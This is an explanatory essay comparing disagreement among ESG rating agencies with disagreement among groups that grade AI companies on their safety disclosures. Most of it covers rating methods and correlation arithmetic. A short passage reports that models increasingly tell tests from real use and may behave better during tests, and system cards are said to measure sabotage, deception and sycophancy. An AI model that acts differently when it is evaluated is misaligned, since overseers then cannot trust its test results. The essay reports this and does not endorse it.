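# What Disagreement Among Sustainability Ratings Teaches About AI Safety Disclosures

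## What are sustainability ratings and AI safety disclosures?

An ESG rating is a score for how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters, such as its carbon emissions, its treatment of workers and the make-up of its board. Specialised agencies produce these ratings, mainly for investors who want to compare thousands of companies without studying each one. AI safety disclosures are newer, and include anything an AI company publishes about the risks of its models and what it does about them. Several outside groups now grade AI companies on these disclosures, much as ESG agencies grade banks and manufacturers.

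Outsiders cannot see most of what happens inside AI companies or the companies that ESG agencies rate, so they depend on what the companies report and often on a rater who interprets those reports. ESG agencies have done this work since the 1980s, with paying customers and large staffs, and they still disagree widely about the same companies. Their disagreement raises the question of how much anyone can learn from an AI company's safety figures.

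### ESG ratings

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) defines an ESG rating as an opinion or score on a company's environmental, social or governance profile, or on its risks or impact in those areas. The rater must use an established method and a defined ranking system. The definition covers assessments by human analysts and scores that a fixed statistical model computes without them. It excludes raw data and whatever a company publishes about itself. Agencies have generally needed authorisation to issue ratings in the EU since 2 July 2026, according to a notice from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA.

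The first sustainability rating agency dates to 1983, according to *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), the best-known study of disagreement among these agencies. Its early customers were a specialised group that included faith-based investors. As sustainable investing grew, large financial firms bought the early agencies. Moody's and S&P Global, both better known for credit ratings, each acquired an ESG rater in 2019. *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (Pfaff and Utermarck, 2026) reports a survey of investors who manage about $28 trillion. The respondents named MSCI, Sustainalytics, ISS and S&P Global as the top providers, and each subscribed to about six providers, compared with the two or three that investors typically rely on for credit ratings.

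The agencies draw on company reports, questionnaires, government records and material from campaign groups, and they fill gaps with estimates. Investors usually pay for the ratings, but some companies buy ratings of themselves, and some non-profit raters give away some or all of their work.

Investors use sustainability ratings to comply with investment mandates (such as a pension fund's rules on what it may hold), to press companies for changes, to analyse risk and to advertise funds. How much investors rely on them is less clear. Kumar, Hiremath and colleagues, writing for the London School of Economics, cite a 2020 survey in which about 55% of investors named ESG ratings as a source they consulted, about the same share as named direct contact with the company. They also find that investors mostly treat a rating as one input among many, and that those without their own analysts rely on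 ratings most.

Many sustainability ratings measure how well a company manages environmental and social risks to its own finances. MSCI tells users that its ratings are not a general measure of corporate "goodness". A company could pollute heavily and still score well on such a scale if the pollution posed little threat to its profits.

### Credit ratings as a contrast

A credit rating predicts whether a borrower will default (fail to repay), so anyone can later check the rating against what happened. Kumar and colleagues point out that ESG ratings have no such event to predict. An investor who cares about a factory's effect on the climate and one who cares about the climate's effect on the factory want different numbers, and no later event will prove either of them right.

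Berg and colleagues add that financial reporting standards have had a century to converge, while companies can still largely choose what sustainability information they report and how. Credit raters therefore have more uniform data to work with, as well as a clearer question to answer.

AI safety resembles ESG on both counts. "Safe" covers many properties, from refusing to help a bomb-maker to staying under human control, and the companies largely choose what to report. Some of these properties can be checked later, since users will eventually find out whether a model gives dangerous instructions. But for the most severe risks, the event that would provide this check, as a default does for a credit rating, would be a catastrophe.

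### Correlation and rank correlation

Researchers usually express agreement between raters as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores move together. Many write it as a percentage. Suppose three raters score five companies out of 100:

| Company | Rater X | Rater Y | Rater Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 95 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 90 | 30 |
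| D | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 10 |

To calculate the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between X and Y, we subtract each rater's average from its scores, multiply the two differences for each company, and add up the products. Both raters average 70. The products are 20 × 10 = 200 for company A, 10 × −10 = −100 for B, zero for C and D, and −20 × −20 = 400 for E, for a total of 500. We then divide by the highest total possible for scores with this much spread, here 1,000, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

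Rank correlation (Spearman's) applies the same idea to the order of the companies and ignores the gaps between scores. X and Z put the five companies in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Their ordinary correlation is only 0.90, because Z's score for company A is far above the rest. When there are no ties, a shortcut formula gives the rank correlation as 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. For X and Y, the squared differences are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which sum to 10, so the rank correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5 again.

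Two raters can disagree a lot and still have a correlation of 0.5. X's second-best company is Y's second-worst, and X rates Y's top company as middling. The correlation also doesn't measure how harsh a rater is overall. If Y took 30 points off every company, it would stay the same. When there are few companies, small changes in the scores can shift the correlation considerably. If Y had swapped its scores for A and C, it would have been 0.7. This matters for AI, where a grader may cover fewer than ten companies.

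For scale, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a study of AI safety tests, note that scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Berg and colleagues put the correlation between credit ratings at 99%, against an average of 54% for the ESG ratings they compared. The 99% calls for some caution because they offer it as an illustration, calculated by turning letter grades into whole numbers in data from a 1998 study. But a separate comparison published by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, found correlations of 94% to 96% among three credit agencies for 400 companies, so the contrast with ESG ratings holds even if the 99% is not exact.

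Raters can also agree and still be wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit agencies gave their top grade to assets that proved worthless.

### What AI companies publish

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Typically the company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches that threshold. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of this risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law.

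A system card, which some companies call a model card, comes out with a particular model and reports its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers the model's capabilities, safeguards, honesty and behaviour when it acts on a user's behalf. It also includes an alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its developer intended and has sections on sabotage and on whether the model can tell that it is being tested. These documents are long, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later Anthropic card, treats more than 200 pages as normal.

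In the system card, the company itself judges whether a model meets the thresholds in its framework, and this judgement can have large consequences. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged that the model did not meet the next threshold, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic expressed "some uncertainty" about this judgement, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version.

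Alignment metrics are the numbers in these documents meant to show how far a model behaves as intended. Common ones track deception, compliance with harmful requests, and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most such measures, including sycophancy, with a few minor regressions. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI likewise described its new model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. Readers can use such comparisons to see which way a company's models are moving, but not to judge how a competitor's model would do on the same test or whether the new model is safe enough for a given use. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added the caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

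Survey answers make up the remaining material. Graders send companies questionnaires about matters that the published documents cover poorly, such as protections for whistleblowers.

### Who grades AI companies

The most prominent grader is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using public documents, benchmark results and a company survey. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk. Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, not on how safe their models are. AI Lab Watch, a website that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024, scored companies on what they were doing to avert extreme risks.

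These groups publish their grades for free, so they lack the investor fees that fund most ESG agencies. They also have far fewer companies to compare. MSCI alone rated 9,662 firms in the 2014 data that Berg and colleagues used.

### From practice to conclusion

In both fields, information passes through five links before it reaches a reader. The table shows these links for two examples, workplace safety at a manufacturer and sycophancy at an AI company.

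| Link | Manufacturer | AI company | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Managers maintain the machines well or badly | Developers train a model that flatters users more or less | The company improves what raters check and neglects the rest |
| Measurement | Managers count the injuries that workers report | Testers count flattering answers to a set of prompts | The count misses part of the problem |
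| Publication | The annual report includes an injury rate | The system card includes a sycophancy rate | The company withholds bad results or picks a kind comparison |
| Rating | An agency works the rate into a social score | A grader works the card into a letter grade | Raters choose different attributes, measures and weights, or let a general impression colour the details |
| Reading | An investor buys the shares | A customer or an official trusts the model | The reader takes the score to mean something it does not |

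At the practice link, Berg and colleagues warn that a chief executive whose pay depends on one rating may improve that rating and little else. The measurement link has a complication for AI that doesn't arise with factories. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a model may behave better during a test than it does afterwards.

If a company's test misses a flaw, every grader who relies on the system card repeats the mistake, and the graders may agree perfectly. Disagreement between raters mostly reveals problems in the rating step, and their agreement is weak evidence that measurement and publication went well. Raters can partly avoid this problem by using evidence that did not come from the company. An ESG agency can consult government records, and an AI grader can use outsiders' tests of a released model. Neither has much access to training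 runs or models that a company uses only internally.

### Greenwashing and safetywashing

Greenwashing means making a company look more sustainable than it is. Jay Westerveld coined the word to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment, and saved on laundry. The term "ethics-washing" came later and refers to technology companies. Harcourt notes in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that it was modeled on "greenwashing" and "whitewashing".

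Safetywashing means making a model or a company look safer than it is. The word reached AI safety circles in writing through *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong. Scholl expected that as AI safety attracted money and attention, more people would be tempted to present their projects as helpful to the field. His example was a start-up that advertised its plan to train AI on every available software interface as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl found little when he searched for the word before posting, but a commenter on the post remembered hearing it often among AI ethics researchers in 2018, so Scholl probably popularised the term rather than invented it.

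A second post, *Beware safety washing*, listed likely tactics on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. A company might choose whichever idea of safety suits it, or publicise a safety team while giving the team little power. One reader objected to the analogy with greenwashing, arguing that outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people could use the accusation to attack anyone with a different view of it. The objection is a good one, and it applies to AI safety grades as much as to the term "safety washing".

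In 2024, Ren and colleagues gave the term "safetywashing" a technical sense: presenting gains in a model's general capability as gains in safety. They detect it by computing the rank correlation between models' scores on a safety test and on tests of general capability. This answers part of the objection, because two people with opposed ideas of safety can still agree on whether a score simply rises as models get more capable. The correlation can't show whose idea is right, and Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation doesn't make a safety test a good one.

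## Why do sustainability raters disagree about the same company?

Two agencies can score the same company differently for three reasons. They may look at different attributes, as when only one counts lobbying (scope divergence). They may measure the same attribute differently, as when one judges labour practices by staff turnover and the other by the number of labour lawsuits (measurement divergence). Or they may give the same attributes different importance (weight divergence).

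How an investor can resolve a disagreement between ratings depends on its cause. An investor who dislikes an agency's weights can apply new ones, and one who thinks the agency covers too much can drop the extra categories. But if two agencies disagree about how well a company treats its workers, the investor can't find out which is right by reweighting or dropping scores.

Chatterji, Durand and colleagues (2016), in *Do Ratings of Firms Converge?*, compared six well-established raters and found surprisingly little agreement. The disagreement remained after they adjusted for the raters' stated differences over what social responsibility means. They concluded that the ratings had low validity, meaning that the scores did not reliably measure what they were supposed to. However, they had only a small part of the data behind the scores, so they could not tell how much each cause contributed to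 the disagreement. Berg and colleagues obtained the full set of underlying indicators from six agencies and measured how much each of the three causes contributed.

### How much the six raters disagree

Berg and colleagues compared 2014 ratings from KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. That year had the largest common sample that included KLD, which most academic research up to then had relied on. All six agencies rated 924 of the same companies. These companies had better average scores than the agencies' full lists, so the results describe a somewhat select group. They rescaled each agency's scores to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, which removes any overall harshness or leniency.

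Berg and colleagues found that the correlation between pairs of agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Sustainalytics and Moody's were the pair that agreed most. The average correlation was 0.53 for environmental scores, 0.42 for social scores and 0.30 for governance scores. KLD and MSCI agreed least with the other agencies. KLD's low agreement may be partly due to how researchers calculate its ratings. KLD supplied only lists of strengths and weaknesses, so Berg and colleagues followed the usual academic practice of subtracting the number of weaknesses from the number of strengths.

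They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and random scoring gives about 0. The six agencies had an alpha of 0.55. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, preferred values above 0.8 and treated 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. When all the raters' scores have the same average and spread, alpha is close to the average correlation, so the 0.55 is hardly independent evidence. Alpha is useful here mainly because it has a conventional minimum, and the ratings fall below it.

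A company could be in Sustainalytics' top tenth while another agency rated it below average. Each agency's top fifth held about 184 companies, but only 15 companies were in the top fifth of all six ratings. Random ratings would have produced fewer than one such company, so the agencies agree somewhat on which companies are leaders. Still, an investor who required a top-fifth rating from all six agencies would have had few companies to choose from.

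### How to compare ratings built from different parts

The agencies divide their ratings into different parts. Moody's used 38 indicators and Refinitiv used 282, and the agencies arranged their indicators in different hierarchies. Berg and colleagues listed all 709 indicators and sorted them by the attribute each was meant to capture, regardless of method or data source. They created a category whenever indicators from at least two agencies described an attribute that no existing category covered, which gave 64 categories.

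All six agencies covered ten of these categories, including water, energy, supply chains, and health and safety. Only three covered taxes. Each indicator with no counterpart at any other agency became its own category. Refinitiv had 42 such indicators, mostly economic measures such as growth in net income.

Next, the researchers averaged each agency's indicators within a category to get a category score. Refinitiv's water score, for example, combined indicators for water use, recycling and discharge, while MSCI's came from a single indicator for water stress management.

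The researchers then estimated how much weight each agency gave each category by finding the non-negative weights that best reproduced the agency's published ratings from its category scores. This simple weighted sum explained 90% to 99% of the variation in five agencies' ratings and 79% in MSCI's. The figure was lower for MSCI because it varies its weights by industry, and within single industries the figure rose well above 90%. The method also treats a missing score as a sign of poor performance, which is debatable but let the researchers avoid discarding many categories.

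The raters' estimated weights differed greatly. KLD gave the most weight to climate risk management, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's gave the most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. These differences alone do not show that weights explain most of the disagreement.

### Splitting the gap between two ratings

Call the two agencies X and Y. Let C stand for a category score and w for its weight, so that an agency's rating is the sum of C × w over its categories. The gap between the two ratings of a company then has three parts:

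- **Scope** is the sum of C × w over the categories that only X covers, minus the same sum for the categories that only Y covers.
- **Measurement** is the sum of (C of X − C of Y) × w* over the shared categories. Here w* is a compromise set of weights, which Berg and colleagues estimated by fitting both agencies' ratings at once. Because both agencies get the same weights, only their scores can differ.
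- **Weight** is what remains: the sum of C of X × (w of X − w*) − C of Y × (w of Y − w*) over the shared categories.

For example, suppose agencies X and Y both score three firms on water and labour, but only X considers lobbying and only Y considers taxes. Scores are points above or below the average firm. X's weights are 0.5 for water, 0.3 for labour and 0.2 for lobbying. Y's are 0.3 for water, 0.5 for labour and 0.2 for taxes.

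| Firm | Water (X / Y) | Labour (X / Y) | Lobbying (X) | Taxes (Y) | X's rating | Y's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −2 |
| G | 0 / 10 | −10 / −10 | −10 | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| H | −10 / −10 | 0 / 10 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 2 |

X's favourite, firm F, comes last with Y, and the gap between its ratings is 12 points. For simplicity, take the compromise weight halfway between the agencies' own, at 0.4 for both shared categories. The scope part for F is 10 × 0.2 − (−10 × 0.2) = 4. The measurement part is (10 − 0) × 0.4 for water plus the same for labour, which makes 8. The weight part is zero, because X's extra weight on water and its lower weight on labour cancel out when F scores the same on both. The full results are:

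| Firm | Gap (X − Y) | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| G | −5 | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| H | −7 | 0 | −4 | −3 |
| Share of divergence | 100% | 31% | 66% | 3% |

The shares in the last row summarise all the firms. Berg and colleagues measure total divergence by the variance of the gap, and define each part's share as its covariance with the gap divided by that variance. Because every column here averages zero, the shares can be calculated directly from sums of products. The squared gaps are 144, 25 and 49, which add up to 218. For scope, the products of each firm's scope part and its gap are 48, 20 and 0, which add up to 68, so the share is 68/218, or 31%. The corresponding totals are 144 for measurement and 6 for weight. The three shares always add up to 100% because the three parts add up to the gap.

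Weight accounts for only 3% of the disagreement, even though X and Y have opposite priorities. Their weights narrow the gap by 3 points for G and widen it by 3 points for H, so the effects mostly cancel in the total. A part's share can even be negative if it usually narrows the overall gap.

### Measurement matters most and weights matter little

Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the divergence to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight, on average across the 15 pairs of agencies. Making every agency use the same weights would therefore achieve little. Agreeing on a common list of categories would help more, but differences in measurement, the largest source of disagreement, would remain.

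Weights can still matter for a single company. Refinitiv rated the mining company Barrick Gold much higher than KLD did in 2014. Measurement explained about half of the gap, and scope and weight about a quarter each. The agencies' different scores for executive pay alone accounted for about a third of the gap.

The averages also hide large differences between pairs:

| Pair | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
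|---|---|---|---|
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Moody's and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Average of the 10 pairs without MSCI | 23% | 67% | 10% |

KLD and MSCI belonged to the same company by 2014 and probably shared much of their data, which would explain why they differed mainly in what they covered. MSCI has "exposure scores", which indicate how much an issue matters to a particular company. No other agency in the study had an equivalent, so Berg and colleagues count them as a difference in scope, but acknowledge that the scores essentially work as company-specific weights. Part of MSCI's scope divergence is therefore arguably a disagreement about weights.

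This is a reason to be careful with the 6%. Without MSCI, the share of divergence due to weight rises to 10% (last row of the table), which is still small. One could also treat all scope divergence as a form of weight divergence, since leaving out an attribute resembles giving it a weight of zero. Disagreement about what matters would then account for 44% of the total, still less than disagreement about how to measure it. Berg and colleagues keep the two apart because agencies usually collect no data on attributes outside their scope, so an investor cannot simply add them back with a new weight.

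### How far the result depends on the method

The split between scope and measurement depends on how broadly the researchers define the categories. If they had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between raters, and all of the divergence would have counted as scope. If they had used a single category called "sustainability", all of it would have counted as measurement. The 56% figure is specific to the 64 categories they used, which fall between these extremes.

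Berg and colleagues tested this by re-sorting the indicators into 26 broader categories from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, a body that sets reporting standards. As expected, measurement's share of the disagreement rose, to 60%. When they repeated the analysis on 2017 data, without KLD, measurement was again the largest source.

A different statistical method gave a less clear ranking. The researchers predicted one agency's rating from another's, then added variables for scope, measurement and weight to see how much each improved the prediction. The variables overlap, so the improvement from each depends on the order in which they are added. Scope and measurement each explained a further 14% to 35% of the variation, while weight explained only 1% to 4%. So the evidence that weight contributes little to the disagreement is stronger than the evidence that measurement contributes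 more than scope.

A student thesis, *ESG score and rater effect* (Zuccherato, 2025), applied the three-way split to variation within Refinitiv's own data and attributed 30% to measurement, 45% to scope and 25% to weighting. Although the thesis did not compare agencies, its result is another reason not to treat 56/38/6 as fixed proportions.

Measurement divergence can also arise when both agencies are accurate. For example, one may look at how much water a factory recycles and another at whether the factory sits in a dry region. Berg and colleagues describe their result as "a fundamental disagreement about the underlying data", which seems too strong for cases like this one.

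Some of the disagreement is about plain facts. Whether a company has joined the UN Global Compact, a public pledge on responsible business, should leave no room for judgement, yet the agencies' scores for it correlated at 0.92 instead of 1. The correlation was 0.59 for whether the same person serves as chief executive and chair of the board, which is equally easy to check. On lobbying, Sustainalytics' and Moody's scores were negatively correlated, so companies that scored well with one tended to score badly with the other.

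Raters often agreed less on category scores than on overall environmental scores. The average correlation was 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, compared with 0.53 for the overall environmental score. One explanation is that each category score contains some random error, which partly cancels out when a rater adds the categories up. Users who turn to category scores for more precision may therefore be relying on less reliable measures.

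### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues found that some measurement divergence follows a pattern. An agency that gives a company a good score in one category tends to give it good scores in others too. They call this the rater effect, known in psychology as the halo effect. It makes the divergence harder to deal with, because an investor could cancel purely random errors by averaging several agencies' scores.

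The test for a rater effect used the categories that all six agencies shared and measured how much of the variation in scores could be explained. Which company was being scored explained 22%. This figure captures any general quality that all the agencies recognise, so a company that is well run across the board doesn't by itself produce a rater effect. Adding which agency had scored that company raised the figure to 38%. In a version that already accounted for how each company did in each category, the same step raised it from 47% to 62%. The rater effect therefore explains about 15% of the variation.

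That figure is probably too high. Any statistical model fits better when it gains thousands of extra variables, even meaningless ones, and this test adds one for nearly every combination of company and agency. With 924 companies, six agencies and ten shared categories, a rough calculation suggests that random scores would have produced an increase of 5 to 7 percentage points. This leaves an effect of perhaps 10%, which is still substantial.

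A second test looked at each agency separately. If an agency's category scores rise and fall together, a few of them should predict its overall rating. For S&P Global, a tenth of the categories explained 75% of the rating. The pattern was much weaker for KLD and MSCI. This test can't distinguish a halo from companies that really are good or bad at everything, but it suggests why weights matter so little. If an agency gave a company the same score in every category, the company's rating would be the same under any set of weights.

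Berg and colleagues did not establish what causes the rater effect, but one explanation they propose is that many agencies may assign analysts to companies instead of topics. One person would then score a company on everything from pollution to pay, and a good overall impression of the company would influence each score. An agency could avoid this by having one analyst score every company on water, but that analyst would know each company less well.

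The rater effect could also come from scoring rules rather than raters' impressions of a company. S&P Global told the researchers that under some raters' rules, a company can't score well on an indicator if it leaves the matching question blank on a questionnaire, however good its actual performance. A company that skips one question probably skips others, so its scores fall together. In that case, the rater effect would partly reflect how diligently companies fill in questionnaires. Berg and colleagues also mention, but don't test, the possibility that raters might have financial reasons to inflate some scores.

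Whatever the cause, averaging the agencies' scores is only a partial solution. It dilutes any one agency's halo effect, but an agency's errors about a company point in the same direction across many categories, so they don't cancel out within its rating as random errors would.

### Different peer groups

Most agencies grade companies relative to others in the same industry, but they define industries differently. *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) studied this using ratings of 1,742 companies by MSCI, Refinitiv, S&P Global and Sustainalytics from 2013 to 2019. Refinitiv placed British American Tobacco among food and beverage companies, while MSCI and S&P Global placed it under tobacco. Even those two compared it with different companies, since S&P Global's tobacco group in 2014 had nine members and MSCI's had 36 peers.

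This study also covers Barrick, which S&P Global ranked first of 26 companies in metals and mining and MSCI ranked third of 12 in precious metals. After rescaling, the two scores were three standard deviations apart, although Barrick reported its data under an established industry standard.

Random errors about individual companies should mostly cancel out in an industry average. Kim and colleagues found that disagreement about industry averages was still 42% as large as disagreement about companies within their industries, which suggests that random errors are not the only cause. For environmental scores it was 66% as large, which is surprising because environmental data are supposed to be the most objective.

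One study isolated the effect of peer groups by simulating scores for companies on which Refinitiv and S&P Global both supplied raw figures for the same metrics, so scope and weights could not differ. When the simulation also kept differences in the raw measurements small, peer groups accounted for about 30% of the disagreement between industries, almost eight times the share due to measurement. Most of the remainder came from scoring methods, such as whether an agency scores performance alone or averages it with disclosure. When the raw measurements differed substantially, peer groups had about half as much effect as measurement.

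The simulation used a limited sample, so Kim and colleagues looked for the same effect in real events. The Global Industry Classification Standard, which MSCI and S&P developed together, underwent major revisions in 2014, 2016 and 2018. After these revisions, industry-level disagreement increased for companies in the affected industries, while company-specific disagreement barely changed. This supports the idea that redrawing a peer group can change ratings even when the companies themselves have not changed.

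The finding also affects how to read the 56%, because some of the indicators that Berg and colleagues used already rank a company against its peers, as Refinitiv's do. If two agencies compared a company with different peers, their method would count the resulting difference in scores mostly as measurement divergence, even if both agencies had the same facts about the company.

### What newer ratings show

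The three-way split across agencies is based on ratings from 2014 and 2017, but several later studies have checked whether the agencies still disagree. In *ESG ratings*, Anselmi and Petrella (2025) compared scores from LSEG (the new owner of Refinitiv) and Bloomberg for European and American companies from 2010 to 2020. They found that the divergence was "vast and mainly increasing", especially in the United States and on social matters.

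Correlations were even lower in *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which used mostly 2020 scores from four agencies for the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. The highest was 0.50, between S&P Global and Refinitiv, and two of the three correlations involving Sustainalytics were negative. These figures are less reliable than those of Berg and colleagues, partly because the sample is a small group of unusually similar companies, all very large and American, which tends to lower correlations. Sustainalytics had also introduced a new rating in 2018 that measures unmanaged risk, so higher scores are worse. If Zhang and colleagues used that rating without reversing the scale, the two negative correlations should be positive, at 0.16 and 0.34, and the third should be negative, which would still be poor agreement.

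Ratings that agree poorly can still be informative. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) concluded that the agencies' scores contain some signal, particularly in how they relate to stock returns. By contrast, Anselmi and Petrella found no effect of ESG scores on returns after accounting for other risks. Random error in the scores may partly explain that result, since it makes any real relationship with returns look weaker than it is.

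Researchers also differ on how much of the disagreement is a problem. Berg and colleagues regard differences in scope and weight as legitimate, and possibly useful, because investors care about different things. They object mainly to differences in measurement, because they think ratings should rest on facts that someone can check. Anselmi and Petrella see some value in disagreement generally, because it discourages investors from relying on a single rating, as many did with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

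## Do the groups that grade AI companies disagree in the same way?

Four groups grade AI companies on overlapping questions, and their rankings agree more closely than those of the ESG agencies. All four rank Anthropic first and xAI last among the five companies they all cover. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because it covers only a handful of companies, and the graders read many of the same company documents and borrow from one another.

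### What each group grades

The Future of Life Institute graded nine AI companies in its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, using 37 indicators in six domains and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five of the companies answered the Institute's survey. Seven reviewers each graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided for themselves how much each indicator in a domain should count. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains with equal weight.

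Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65 on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0. The letter grades round down, so a tiny drop in score can lower a company's grade. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 from 2.31 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), and its grade fell from a C+ to a C.

Because the domains have equal weights, an average indicator counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. Existential Safety has four and Information Sharing has ten, so an average indicator in Existential Safety counts two and a half times as much. One Information Sharing indicator records whether the company completed the Institute's own survey, and another records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A company can therefore lose credit for not answering its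 grader's questions, as S&P Global described in ESG ratings, or for holding a different view on policy.

SaferAI's ratings are much narrower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored only the published safety frameworks of 12 companies, not their system cards or research papers. It uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework is scored from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) on each criterion, and wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The criteria are grouped into four dimensions that count equally, and each criterion has a fixed weight within its dimension.

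Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. xAI scored 16%, below the median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had published on each criterion would score 51%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so these scores are not its latest.

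*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator they satisfied. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 concern the model itself and 36 concern its use. Three companies that sell mainly to businesses scored highest, with 95 for IBM, 72 for Writer and 66 for AI21 Labs. None of the three appears in the other rankings. Among the remaining companies, Anthropic scored highest, with 46.

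The last of the four, AI Lab Watch (2025), scored seven companies in seven categories, weighted from 6% for planning to 27% for risk assessment. The scores date from July 2025, and Stein-Perlman last updated the site that September, so they are now mainly of historical interest. He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information, though he thought the numbers were much better than nothing.

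### How closely the rankings match

The table shows every company that at least two of the groups scored.

| Company | AI Safety Index (summer 2026) | SaferAI | Transparency Index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 41 | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 | 5% |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | – | 26 | – |
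| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | 32 | 1% |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | 18 | – |
| Amazon | – | 18% | 39 | – |
| Microsoft | – | 18% | – | 3% |

The Transparency Index scores Google as a whole. Its totals for Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI come from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and its totals for Meta and Mistral come from Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

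The author calculated the rank correlations below from these scores. The SaferAI and AI Safety Index rankings differ only in that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

| Pair of graders | Shared companies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.94 |
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 5 | 0.90 |
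| Transparency Index and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.83 |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.81 |
| AI Safety Index and Transparency Index | 8 | 0.79 |
| SaferAI and Transparency Index | 6 | 0.54 |

The average correlation is 0.80, well above the 0.54 that Berg and colleagues found among ESG agencies. Berg and colleagues used ordinary correlations, but using them here makes little difference. They are 0.87 between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI, 0.84 between the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index, and 0.55 between SaferAI and the Transparency Index.

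Five to eight companies are too few to establish much, though. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of those would give a correlation of 0.9 or more with any given ranking, so chance alone would produce such a match about 4% of the time. It would produce a correlation as high as the 0.54 between SaferAI and the Transparency Index about 15% of the time. For the 0.9, a standard approximation, which is crude for so small a sample, gives a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 0.99, which includes the ESG average.

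The correlation is also very sensitive to small changes in the scores. The 0.9 compares SaferAI's study with a much later AI Safety Index. In the winter edition, which is closer in time to the study, xAI scored above Meta, 1.17 to 1.10, and the correlation with SaferAI was only 0.7. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) also put xAI above Meta, 1.23 to 1.06, and gives the same correlation of 0.7. So a difference of less than a tenth of a point on a scale of more than four determines whether the two graders appear to agree very well or fairly well.

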